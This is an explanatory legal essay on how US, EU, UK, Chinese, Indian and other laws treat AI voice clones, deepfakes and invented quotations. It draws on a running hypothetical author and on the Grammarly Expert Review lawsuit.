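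An individual who publishes an unauthorised replica would owe $5,000 per work, or the victim's actual losses plus the profits from the use if those come to more. A company that is not an online platform, or a platform that had tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules, would owe at least $25,000 per work. A platform that had not tried could owe up to $750,000. The bill also covers software, but only products that are designed or marketed to replicate specific people without permission, or that have little other commercial use. It would not normally cover a general voice-cloning tool, even if a customer used it to clone Brockett.

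A disclaimer is no defence under the bill and could even hurt the defendant. A person who publishes a replica is liable only if they knew that it was an unauthorised replica, or deliberately avoided finding out. If the bookshop chain's advert ended with the words "AI-generated voice, not endorsed by Hanne Brockett", the chain would come close to admitting it knew that the voice was a replica and that she had not authorised it. The committee exempted replicas that resemble an unknown person by pure coincidence, but a line stating that any resemblance is accidental does not count as evidence of coincidence.

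The bill would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. Donaldson notes that the ELVIS Act would survive, and AB 1836 meets the cutoff by one day. New York's December 2025 amendment came too late, so the federal right would presumably override it for films and songs.

### The free-speech objections

Actors, record labels, YouTube and TikTok all back the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, gathered more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Several senators let the bill through committee despite doubts. Mike Lee worried that it could chill free speech. Alex Padilla thought the new version was much improved but wanted its duties better fitted to music services, game developers and platforms of different sizes.

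NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objects that platforms will remove lawful material because removal is safer. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) similarly warns in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who dislikes a piece of speech can have it removed by complaining.

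The bill's incentives support this objection. A platform that ignores a valid notice risks damages, while one that removes a lawful parody owes the comedian nothing under the bill. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes something is not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. The bill does not extend this protection to a platform that recognises the replica but reasonably believes it is satire, even though satire is harder to judge.

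The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the exclusions because they form a closed list, so speech that courts already protect could become unlawful when made with AI. It also argues that requiring satire to be "bona fide" and serve the public interest makes it easier for the target of a joke to argue that it isn't protected. Cato cites Senator Peter Welch, who told the committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI advert attacking Representative Becca Balint, a sponsor of the House version, because the advert "was not satire". An attack on a sitting politician is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects, and the example suggests that people could readily use the bill against political opponents.

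Defendants could still argue that the Constitution protects their speech whatever the list contains. But they would have to do so in court, after the video had come down, and the precedents are inconsistent. The US Supreme Court has ruled on the right of publicity only once, in 1977, when it allowed the human cannonball Hugo Zacchini to sue a television station that had broadcast his entire 15-second act on the news. Lower courts have since used several tests to separate protected art from exploitation.

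Another objection is that the right might serve companies better than the people it protects. In a letter on the previous year's version, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) warned that ordinary people, performers and heirs could lose control over rights they already have. It urged Congress to look first at existing law and legislate narrowly to fill any gaps. The new rules on signatures and bankruptcy meet some of that concern, but a record label could still make a broad replica licence a condition of signing a new singer, so long as the contract describes the uses with reasonable specificity.

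Senator Chris Coons, the bill's sponsor, calls it a "real compromise," citing its exemptions and counter-notice procedure. He argues that people should decide how others use their voice and likeness when AI can make them appear to do things they never did. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* notes that the bill also imposes no general duty on platforms to monitor for replicas.

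These arguments did not persuade Senator Ted Cruz, who blocked the bill in September when Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can stop. Cruz cited the risk to satire such as The Onion's and to AI videos like those President Trump shares. Raw Story reported that he had supported the bill in committee and offered to keep working on it. Blackburn described it as a tool against scams that would be illegal offline. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up its version when Donaldson wrote in June. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

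### Laws against impersonation

Scams fall under a different body of law. Laws against impersonation and false endorsement depend on deceit, so an honest label can decide the case.

Since 2011, California has made it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online, without their consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if another person would reasonably believe, or did reasonably believe, that the defendant was the person impersonated. The law covers names and written messages as well as faces and voices. A fake email from Brockett asking her translator for money could fall under it, although the NO FAKES bill would not cover such an email. If the email opened with a clear statement that a parodist had written it, the translator would have no reason to believe it came from Brockett, so the impersonation would not be credible, as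 the crime requires.

New York's highest court dealt with a similar defence in People v. Golb (2014). Raphael Golb had opened email accounts in the names of scholars who disagreed with his father about the Dead Sea Scrolls, and used one to send messages in which the scholar Lawrence Schiffman seemed to admit to plagiarism. Golb claimed that the emails were satire, but readers had no sign that they were a joke. The court upheld convictions for messages he had sent as Schiffman with intent to harm him, but held that merely opening an account in someone else's name was not enough for a conviction.

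Advertisers have sometimes relied on small-print disclaimers. In 1985 Woody Allen sued a video rental chain that had used a lookalike in an advert. A federal judge in New York ruled for Allen under the Lanham Act, because customers were likely to think he had endorsed the chain. She did not decide whether a lookalike's photograph counted as Allen's own picture under the state's Civil Rights Law. She let the actor keep appearing as Allen's double if the adverts made this clear with a conspicuous disclaimer.

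English law relies almost entirely on this approach because it recognises no general right to control one's image. Topshop sold a T-shirt with Rihanna's photograph on it, and she won her claim in 2015 only because buyers were likely to believe she had approved the shirt. A large notice reading "not authorised by Rihanna" might well have defeated that claim. In Brockett's case, a clear spoken notice in the bookshop's advert would be a serious defence in London but a poor one in Los Angeles.

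### Denmark, Germany, China and India

In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding protection against deepfakes to copyright law, with the change originally planned to take effect on 31 March 2026. The proposal would let people object when others share realistic AI-made imitations of their face, voice or other personal characteristics without consent, and they would not have to show commercial use. Performers would get a separate right over imitations of their performances. Both rights would last until 50 years after death. Caricature, satire, parody and social criticism would stay lawful unless the imitation was misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or interests. A label could help show that a video was not misinformation, but it would not replace consent where no exception applied.

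Germany has required consent to publish a person's picture since 1907, with exceptions that include events of contemporary history. For ten years after the person's death, the relatives' consent is required. German courts protect voices through a general right of personality that they derive from the constitution. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using an AI voice that resembled that of Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, in two videos. The YouTuber argued that the videos were satire, but they also promoted his online shop. The court set the damages at what a licence would have cost, an approach similar to that in Midler.

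China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids using information technology to forge someone's likeness, and applies the same rules to voices where they fit. It no longer requires that the use be for profit, as earlier law did. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor surnamed Yin, whose recordings a media company had given to a software company to build a text-to-speech product. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this did not include permission to make an AI version of her voice. Like New York's section 51, the Chinese rule treats rights in a recording as separate from the rights of the person recorded. Close relatives can also sue over the misuse of a dead person's likeness.

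Indian courts have built similar protection without a statute, drawing on privacy, trademark and related law. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, including through AI. In 2024 the Bombay High Court granted similar protection to the singer Arijit Singh, and objected to companies offering tools that convert any recording into a celebrity's voice. Protection after death is much weaker. When the father of the actor Sushant Singh Rajput tried to stop a film based on his son's life, the Delhi High Court held in 2023 that the actor's rights of privacy and publicity had ended when he died.

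## Which AI labels does the law now require?

Unlike the rights over name, face and voice, labelling laws mostly apply whether or not the person consented, because they deal with what the audience knows. Even if Brockett had licensed her voice to the bookshop chain, the chain would have to tell listeners in the European Union that the voice was synthetic.

### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

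The EU AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images, video and text (Article 50(2)) and deployers to visibly label deepfakes and some published text (Article 50(4)).

This split roughly follows what each side can know. A company that runs an image generator can mark every file, but it cannot see which files will end up in an advert, whereas the advertiser can.

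The European Commission explains in its guidelines that providers must also supply a means of detecting the marks, because a mark is useless if nobody can read it. The marks should be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Robust marks still work after ordinary alterations and deliberate attempts to defeat them. Providers need not mark minor edits such as grammar correction, noise reduction or translation, but they must mark speech synthesised in a specific person's voice. An exception covers disabled people who speak through a customised artificial voice, because the software does not change what they mean.

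According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add their marks. The guidelines limit this extension to marks, although the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, mentions it without that limit. An older chatbot therefore had to start identifying itself as AI in August, and a company that made and published a deepfake that month had to label it whatever tool it had used. Deepfakes made before 2 August don't need a label. For text, the publication date counts, so an article generated in July and published in September can need a label.

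A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. Brockett could therefore report an unlabelled advert, but she would not receive any of the fine.

### The test for a deepfake

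The European Commission breaks the AI Act's definition of a deepfake into four conditions, and content has to meet all of them.

The first condition is resemblance, which requires close similarity but not an exact copy. The deployer has to consider how far the content reproduces its subject's distinctive features. A cloned voice that Brockett's readers would recognise from her interviews would meet this condition.

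The subject must also exist, but the Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) gives the example of a photorealistic portrait of an invented person, which meets the definition, whereas a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The duty to label therefore does not depend on whether the content shows a particular person.

Few subjects fall outside the Act's list, which includes people, places and events. "Persons" covers a person's voice, behaviour and performances as well as their face.

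Most disputes will probably be about the last condition, false appearance. Content is inauthentic if it did not come from the source or process it seems to have come from, and untruthful if what it shows is wrong. One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. Even if the results are real and the executive approved every word, the video is a deepfake because the executive never gave the speech. Another example is a newspaper podcast that uses cloned voices of its regular presenters and a guest to discuss the news. The deployer would have to label the podcast even if the presenters had agreed and the news was accurate.

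Whether content is a deepfake depends on how it would strike its foreseeable audience, and the deployer does not have to intend to deceive anyone. If that audience includes children, older people or others who are easier to mislead, it can be enough that those people would take the content for real. Context can also prevent content from counting as a deepfake. For example, a publisher that replicates a voice for a fictional character in an audiobook has not made a deepfake, provided that it does not mislead listeners about who is narrating. An audiobook of Brockett's novel in her own cloned voice presumably would be a deepfake, because listeners would assume that she had read it aloud.

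### Art, satire and private jokes

When a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, deployers must still disclose it, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission's examples are a film with a digital replica of a dead actor and a manipulated image that mocks a politician's policy decisions.

The word "evidently" narrows this considerably. Viewers must be able to tell what the work is, for example from its exaggeration or from where it appears. If a deepfake is both creative and informative, the full duty applies. Purely commercial content gets no relief either, and Reed Smith notes that the guidelines put all their advertising examples under the standard rule. The bookshop chain probably could not call its advert a creative work just because the script was witty.

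The comedian's video of Brockett awarding herself a prize is probably evident satire if it appears on a comedy channel and the prize is absurd. A straight-faced version posted on the day of a real prize ceremony might not be. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply with Article 50. Under the Code, labels on ordinary deepfakes should be embedded in the content, partly so that they survive in clips and screenshots. Art and satire are exempt from those placement rules, and makers of satire may put the notice in the credits or beside the video. This suits the comedian better than Brockett, because if somebody cuts out ten seconds of weeping and reposts them, the clip won't include the notice in the credits.

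Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, complains that there is no detailed guidance on the lighter regime, which is a little harsh given the list of places where the notice can go. But Garina is right that the scope of satire must still be judged case by case. Garina expects this uncertainty to last until authorities start enforcing the rules.

Garina, working from the draft guidelines, thought private individuals might still have to label deepfakes on matters of public interest. The final guidelines do not put that condition on the exemption for personal use. An anonymous reader with a grudge could therefore post a realistic fake of Brockett that reached millions, and the AI Act would not require a label. The image generator's mark should still be in the file, and laws on defamation or image rights might apply.

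### Published text

Text is never a deepfake under the AI Act, so an invented quotation cannot trigger the deepfake rule. Article 50(4) instead makes deployers label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of readers can access it. Neither Brockett's letter to her translator nor the chatbot's biography of her, which goes only to the person who asked, counts as published. Public interest covers politics, health, justice, the environment and any cultural or economic development that people may debate, but not fantasy novels or ordinary advertising copy.

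Deployers don't have to label a text if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised real control over it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spellcheck or cursory sign-off is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

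The magazine's article on library closures clearly concerns a matter of public interest. If an editor had checked the facts properly, somebody would probably have asked Brockett whether she had said the sentence in quotation marks. The magazine printed it, which suggests that nobody asked her, so it may have owed its readers a label. The label would have told them that AI wrote part of the article but not that the quotation was false. The exception for text that an editor has checked is more useful here than the label, because it gives a publisher that wants to avoid labelling a reason to check its quotations. It is unclear how strong that reason is, since the Code lets media companies that already follow editorial standards rely on their existing procedures.

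### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code describes what a mark or a label should look like, which Article 50 does not. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026, Reed Smith reports. Signing is voluntary but has advantages, because authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code and may treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. Adherence does not prove compliance with Article 50.

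Bontcheva and colleagues ask for two marks on images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. One is digitally signed metadata recording that AI made or altered the content, and the other is a watermark that software can detect but people cannot perceive. Plain text in a chat window or on a web page cannot carry metadata, so they ask only for a watermark. They ask for no mark on text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 150 English words, because current watermarks do not work reliably on it. The sentence that the magazine attributed to Brockett is far too short to carry a watermark, and the email turning down her festival invitation probably is too.

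Providers generally have to offer a free detector. So far each watermark tends to need its own detector, so someone checking a suspicious recording may have to try several. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance by sharing a detector or embedding a public signpost that shows which detector to use.

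For visible labels, the Code supplies free icons with the letters "AI". One adds the word "generated" and another adds "modified", because people in user tests found icons with a written explanation clearer. Freshfields notes that the final Code dropped an earlier draft's requirement that deployers classify everything as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. An audio-only deepfake needs a short spoken notice in plain language at the start. Longer broadcasts should repeat the notice where appropriate, and at least after interruptions. A deployer can use a distinctive sound instead, but only if it also teaches the public what the sound means.

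By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the Code's two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 that signed the section on marks include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning. xAI and ElevenLabs, a larger voice-cloning company, are not on that list and must show in another way that they meet the same legal duties. The section on labels has 219 signatories, including Lufthansa, the advertising group Dentsu and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by its chatbot Claude.

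The Code offers little to the person depicted. Like the guidelines, it leaves any legal duty to obtain consent in place, and Bontcheva and colleagues note that the label is not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy. The icon does not show whether the person depicted agreed, so it looks the same on a chief executive's authorised avatar as on a stolen likeness. The mark does not help with this either, because under the guidelines detection tools should not process information about who created the content, for data protection reasons.

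### China, India, South Korea and California

Other governments have divided the work differently.

| Law | In force | Who must label what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services add visible or audible labels to chatbot text, cloned voices, generated faces and similar content, and hidden labels to file metadata. Users declare AI content when they post it. Platforms check for labels and add their own. | No separate fines. Regulators apply existing internet laws. |
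| India, amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Services that offer AI tools prominently label realistic audio and visual content and embed permanent metadata where feasible. Large social media companies make users declare AI content, check the declarations and label it. | Loss of legal immunity for what users post |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | AI businesses tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, label its output, and clearly disclose realistic fake sound, images and video. | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), with a grace period of at least a year |
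| California, AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers with more than a million monthly users put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and supply a free detector. | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |

China's rules are the broadest, because they cover text and place duties on AI services, users and platforms. A platform that finds a hidden label must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds only other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. An AI service can give users a file without a visible label on request, but it must first have them accept responsibility for labelling it, and it must keep a record for at least six months.

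China also connects disclosure to consent more directly than the EU does. Under separate rules in force since January 2023, services that let people edit faces or voices must prompt users to tell the person concerned and get their separate consent. The bookshop chain would see this prompt before it cloned Brockett's voice. It could easily ignore the prompt, but it would at least be reminded to ask her before any harm was done.

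India's rules cover realistic audio and visual content, not text. They require services to label lawful synthetic content and to take reasonable technical steps to stop their tools from producing certain unlawful kinds, including deceptive depictions of real people. Labeling a deceptive fake therefore does not satisfy the rules. India also cut the time platforms have to remove content after an official order from 36 hours to three. Losing immunity for users' posts is a greater threat to a platform than most fines, because it could then be liable for a great many of those posts.

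South Korea puts its duties on AI businesses and generally leaves out people who use their products. A film studio that makes a digital actor with someone else's software has no duty under the Korean Act, whereas in the EU it would be a deployer. California also leaves out the advertiser. Providers must offer a visible label, but users decide whether to include it. The bookshop chain could therefore clone Brockett's voice with a compliant tool, decline the label and still satisfy California's AI Transparency Act. Her remedy there would be the right of publicity.

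### Synthetic performers

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces or creates an advert to disclose conspicuously that it contains a "synthetic performer", if they actually know that it does. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio adverts and AI used only to translate what a human performer says. It also exempts adverts for films, games and similar works if the performer appears in the same way as in the work itself.

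The definition of a synthetic performer covers only invented people: digital creations that seem to be human performers but that viewers would not recognise as any identifiable performer. If the bookshop chain made a television advert with an imaginary reader praising its loyalty card, it would have to disclose that the reader was synthetic. This law would not require disclosure for a replica of Brockett, but the chain would need her written consent under the state's Civil Rights Law.

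This division between two laws makes sense. An invented performer has no rights to infringe, so only the audience and the human actors who lost the job have a complaint, and a label serves the audience. But the division leaves a gap once a real person has consented. Viewers of a licensed digital Brockett could reasonably want to know that she never stood in front of a camera, and the performer law does not entitle them to be told. EU law does, because its deepfake test covers both real and invented people.

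California enacted its own synthetic performer law in September 2026. Advertisers there who copy a real person still need that person's consent under section 3344 of the Civil Code, even if they label the ad.

### Election deepfakes

More than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes, some restricting the content and others requiring a disclaimer. Texas made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Minnesota's 2023 law applies to realistic fakes made without the depicted person's consent and shared near an election with a similar purpose. Florida's 2024 law instead requires a disclaimer on political adverts that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the aim is to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue.

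California passed two laws on deceptive election content in 2024 and lost in court over both. That July, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advert that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to call her the ultimate diversity hire. He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that such manipulation should be illegal, and he signed the two laws in September. AB 2839 let people sue over materially deceptive election content, mostly in the 120 days before a vote, and required satire to carry a disclaimer. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label materially deceptive election content.

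Kohls sued, and in October 2024 Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He reasoned that the Constitution protects false speech about politicians and that the state had not shown that milder responses, such as other people pointing out the fake, would fail. He also rejected the disclaimer required for satire, which had to be as large as the largest other text in the video and, he found, would fill the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment and held that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post, overrode AB 2655. In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's election deepfake law, which had exempted content with a disclaimer.

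Kohls did worse in Minnesota, where a judge refused in January 2025 to block the state's law. The judge reasoned that because Kohls labelled his videos as parody, they were not the kind of realistic fake the law covers, so he had no standing to challenge it. He had chosen to use that label, unlike the one required in California, which would have ruined the joke.

American courts treat a compulsory label as compelled speech, and how closely they examine it depends largely on the kind of speech it is attached to. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to add purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.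 New York's synthetic performer law fits that test fairly well, because it concerns adverts and the required statement is a plain fact. A satirical video about a candidate is political speech, so a state requiring a label on it has to show that the label is a narrow way of serving a compelling interest.

A narrower election rule, such as a short AI notice on paid political adverts, might survive. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that political adverts identify who paid for them, even as it struck down limits on corporate election spending. A short AI notice would resemble that requirement more than California's screen-filling disclaimer did. The argument is weaker for satire that nobody paid to place. It is also unclear how courts would view the hidden marks in California's AI Transparency Act. The marks don't interrupt what viewers see, but a provider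 could still argue that the state is dictating the contents of its files.

Some election fakes break older laws that don't concern labels. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had no part in them. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. In February 2024, it also ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent from the people they call. The ruling gave Biden no say over the use of his voice.

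## What is owed when AI puts written words in someone's mouth?

Most of the newer laws do not cover false written quotes, which can misrepresent a person without copying their voice or face. The EU's definition of a deepfake excludes text, and its separate rule on AI-generated text covers only some published writing.

Julia Angwin, a journalist, and the Authors Guild, which published *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, both responded to the same Grammarly product. In a New York Times essay that FlowingData quotes, Angwin complained that the NO FAKES bill would not protect people's names in text-based services. The Guild has asked Congress to add express protection for authors' names.

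### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly, which has about 40 million daily users, gave its $12-a-month subscribers a feature called Expert Review. The feature used AI to write advice on their drafts and attached real people's names to that advice. The names included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the journalist Kara Swisher, and two dead authors, Carl Sagan and bell hooks. Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, does not appear to have asked any of them for permission.

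Angwin was on the list too. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes what a subscriber saw. The software displayed the messages "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" then appeared under her name, next to passages of the draft. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by her, and a button that inserted sample text into the draft.

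The advice Grammarly presented under real people's names was mostly bland. Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, tested the feature on a colleague's article about a protest. Under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, it suggested opening with sensory details, such as a chant echoing off glass towers. Some of the advice was worse. Angwin (2026), in *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, describes a suggestion under her name for a news article about hospital websites that sent private data to Facebook. It would have replaced the first sentence with an anecdote about a patient named Laura, who did not exist. A reporter who accepted it would have published a fabrication, apparently on the advice of Angwin, an investigative journalist.

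Wired and The Verge reported on the feature in early March 2026. Superhuman responded by giving experts an email address for opting out, although it had never told them they were included. Those who had died, such as Sagan and hooks, could not opt out this way. The television critic Maureen Ryan learned from the news that Grammarly had used her name. Ryan (2026), in *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, objected that the company was leaving it to the people it had harmed to stop the practice.

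On 11 March Superhuman disabled the feature, and Angwin sued in federal court in Manhattan the same day. Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive, said the company had announced the withdrawal before she filed, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). He apologised for a feature that had "missed the mark" but called the legal claims "without merit".

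His defence is that the company presented the suggestions as "inspired by" published work. *Sloppelgängers*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, recounts an interview in which he argued that people deserve attribution when others use their work and that calling the feature impersonation was a stretch. The interviewer was Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, whose name Grammarly had put on a tip about "adding emotional or stakes-based words" to headlines. Patel replied, "You just made something up and put my name on it."

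Angwin's suit relies on California's judge-made right of publicity, section 3344 of the state's Civil Code, and sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. As an alternative, she claims unjust enrichment, meaning that Superhuman unfairly kept money it earned at the writers' expense. None of these claims depends on impersonation. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, and asks for damages, the company's profits from the feature, and an order against further violations.

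The complaint puts the amount at stake above $5 million. Section 3344 guarantees only $750 a person, or a few hundred thousand dollars for several hundred people. The size of any award may therefore depend on how much subscription income Angwin can trace to Expert Review, and Mehrotra says very few people used it. Judge John Koeltl has the case. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no news after the filing.

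### Would a clearer disclaimer have helped?

Superhuman published a disclaimer that references to experts did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement, but Newton found it a few hundred words down a support page. On the product page for Grammarly's *Expert Review*, the company promised "Feedback inspired by real experts" but also said that the tool "feels like having trusted expert reviewers by your side".

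Even if every comment had instead carried the line "Software wrote this. Julia Angwin has not seen your draft and may disagree," it would probably not have protected Grammarly from liability under New York law, because liability under the state's statute does not depend on whether anyone was misled. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, calls the rule binary: once a use counts as advertising or trade, the company either has written consent or is liable. Schneider also points out that Grammarly was sued despite a buried disclaimer, but this is weak evidence, since no disclaimer can stop somebody from suing.

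Superhuman has more room to argue about what counts as trade. New York's courts let publishers inform the public about well-known people, so a guide to what King has written about adverbs can use his name without his consent. A tool that quoted his advice and linked to the page would resemble that guide. But Expert Review put King's name on advice he never gave. The author Benjamin Dreyer got tips from "King" on lorem ipsum, which is meaningless placeholder text.

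California courts protect uses of a person's identity that add significant creative elements. Superhuman could argue that its software did this by composing new advice, but the name was unchanged and made the advice look worth paying for.

A clear disclaimer would matter much more to a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, which requires likely confusion. Angwin did not bring such a claim. Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, rejected one when the product was the actors' own voices, but a name beside an editorial comment looks much more like a sign of endorsement. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) accordingly advises companies to consider what their interface suggests about the source of its output.

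A clear notice would have removed only one of two moral wrongs. Subscribers would not have thought that Angwin had a hand in the comments, and a student with a bad mark would have had less reason to blame her. But Superhuman would still have been using her reputation to sell subscriptions without asking her, much like the forger in Kirkpatrick's example who admits that he signed someone else's cheque.

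An honest notice would also have made the names less useful to the company. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used scholars' names to make AI feedback feel more credible. If he is right, the names worked best on subscribers who overlooked the disclaimer. Superhuman could answer that a name is shorthand for a kind of advice, as when a teacher tells a class to write like Hemingway. That is a fair point if the advice comes from the writer's work, but the lorem ipsum test puts that in doubt.

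Grammarly could have asked for permission first, as other companies have. Kaag recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* under contract for Rebind, whose chatbot uses his words verbatim. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* reports that another AI company offered one of the writers on Grammarly's list $2,000 for a clone made with consent.

Newton admits that Grammarly's conduct is closer to that of ordinary chatbots than he would like. Anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot and have it edit the way Casey Newton would, without asking or paying him. He still thinks Expert Review was worse, because Grammarly made this ability into a product and charged for it. Another difference is that someone who types that request, like the fan who has a chatbot play Hanne Brockett, knows that the real person is not there. Expert Review supplied the names itself, and Newton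 found that he could not choose a particular reviewer.

### The law on false quotation

The right of publicity fits Expert Review better than the magazine's invented quotation, because Expert Review was a product for sale and the quotation appeared in journalism. Brockett's complaint against the magazine is that readers will believe she said the sentence.

The leading American case is Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson for a profile that The New Yorker published in 1983. The profile quoted him as comparing himself to an "intellectual gigolo", a phrase that was not on the tapes. The US Supreme Court said that readers ordinarily take quotation marks to mean the speaker's own words. But it held that a writer who deliberately changes a quotation publishes a knowing falsehood, in defamation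 law, only if the change materially alters the meaning. A jury found for Malcolm in 1994.

The Court also explained that an invented quotation can damage someone in two ways. It can attach a false fact to the speaker, as a fake confession does, or it can make the speaker look bad for having said it, whether or not the statement is true. If the magazine had falsely quoted Brockett as saying that people who use libraries are too stingy to buy books, the quoted sentence would contain no factual claim about her, but her readers would think less of her.

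Malcolm knew where her quotations came from, but a journalist who pastes in an AI-written sentence may honestly think it genuine. A public figure suing that journalist would therefore have to show recklessness, for example that the journalist knew the tool invented quotations and printed one anyway. A private person would usually need to show only carelessness. Printing a quotation that nobody had traced to a recording, a document or the speaker would be good evidence of carelessness.

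Defamation law does not help the named person if the invented words are harmless or flattering. Most American states recognise false light, a privacy claim against someone who publicises a false portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is. In Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a $60,000 award over a Cleveland newspaper's story about a woman whose husband had died in a bridge collapse. The story described her expression as if the reporter had met her, but she was out when he visited.

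New York does not recognise false light, but in the 1960s its highest court let the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn use the Civil Rights Law against an unauthorised biography full of invented dialogue, even though the book was flattering. The court treated the biography as too heavily fictionalised to be protected as factual reporting. An otherwise accurate article would probably not lose that protection because of one invented sentence.

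In 1992, long before Grammarly, Stephen King sued under the Lanham Act over a film titled *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man*. He had no part in making it, and it shared little with his short story. In King v. Innovation Books (1992), a federal appeals court in New York barred the makers from putting his name in front of the title, but let them say that the film was "based upon" his story, because part of it was. The ruling suggests that "inspired by" is a defence only when it is true. For Expert Review, the company would have to show that the advice came from the named writer's work. That may be hard, because Mehrotra said that even the names came "right from the popular LLMs", the models behind ordinary chatbots.

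Under section 84 of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, people can sue anyone who falsely presents them as the author of a literary work, even if they are not professional writers and cannot prove that they lost anything. In the 1990s the London *Evening Standard* ran a spoof called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary" with a photograph of Clark, a Conservative politician famous for his real diaries. Text under the heading explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining Clark's entries. In Clark v. Associated Newspapers (1998), the judge found that many readers would still think Clark was the author, and held that a correction must be as bold and compelling as the false attribution.

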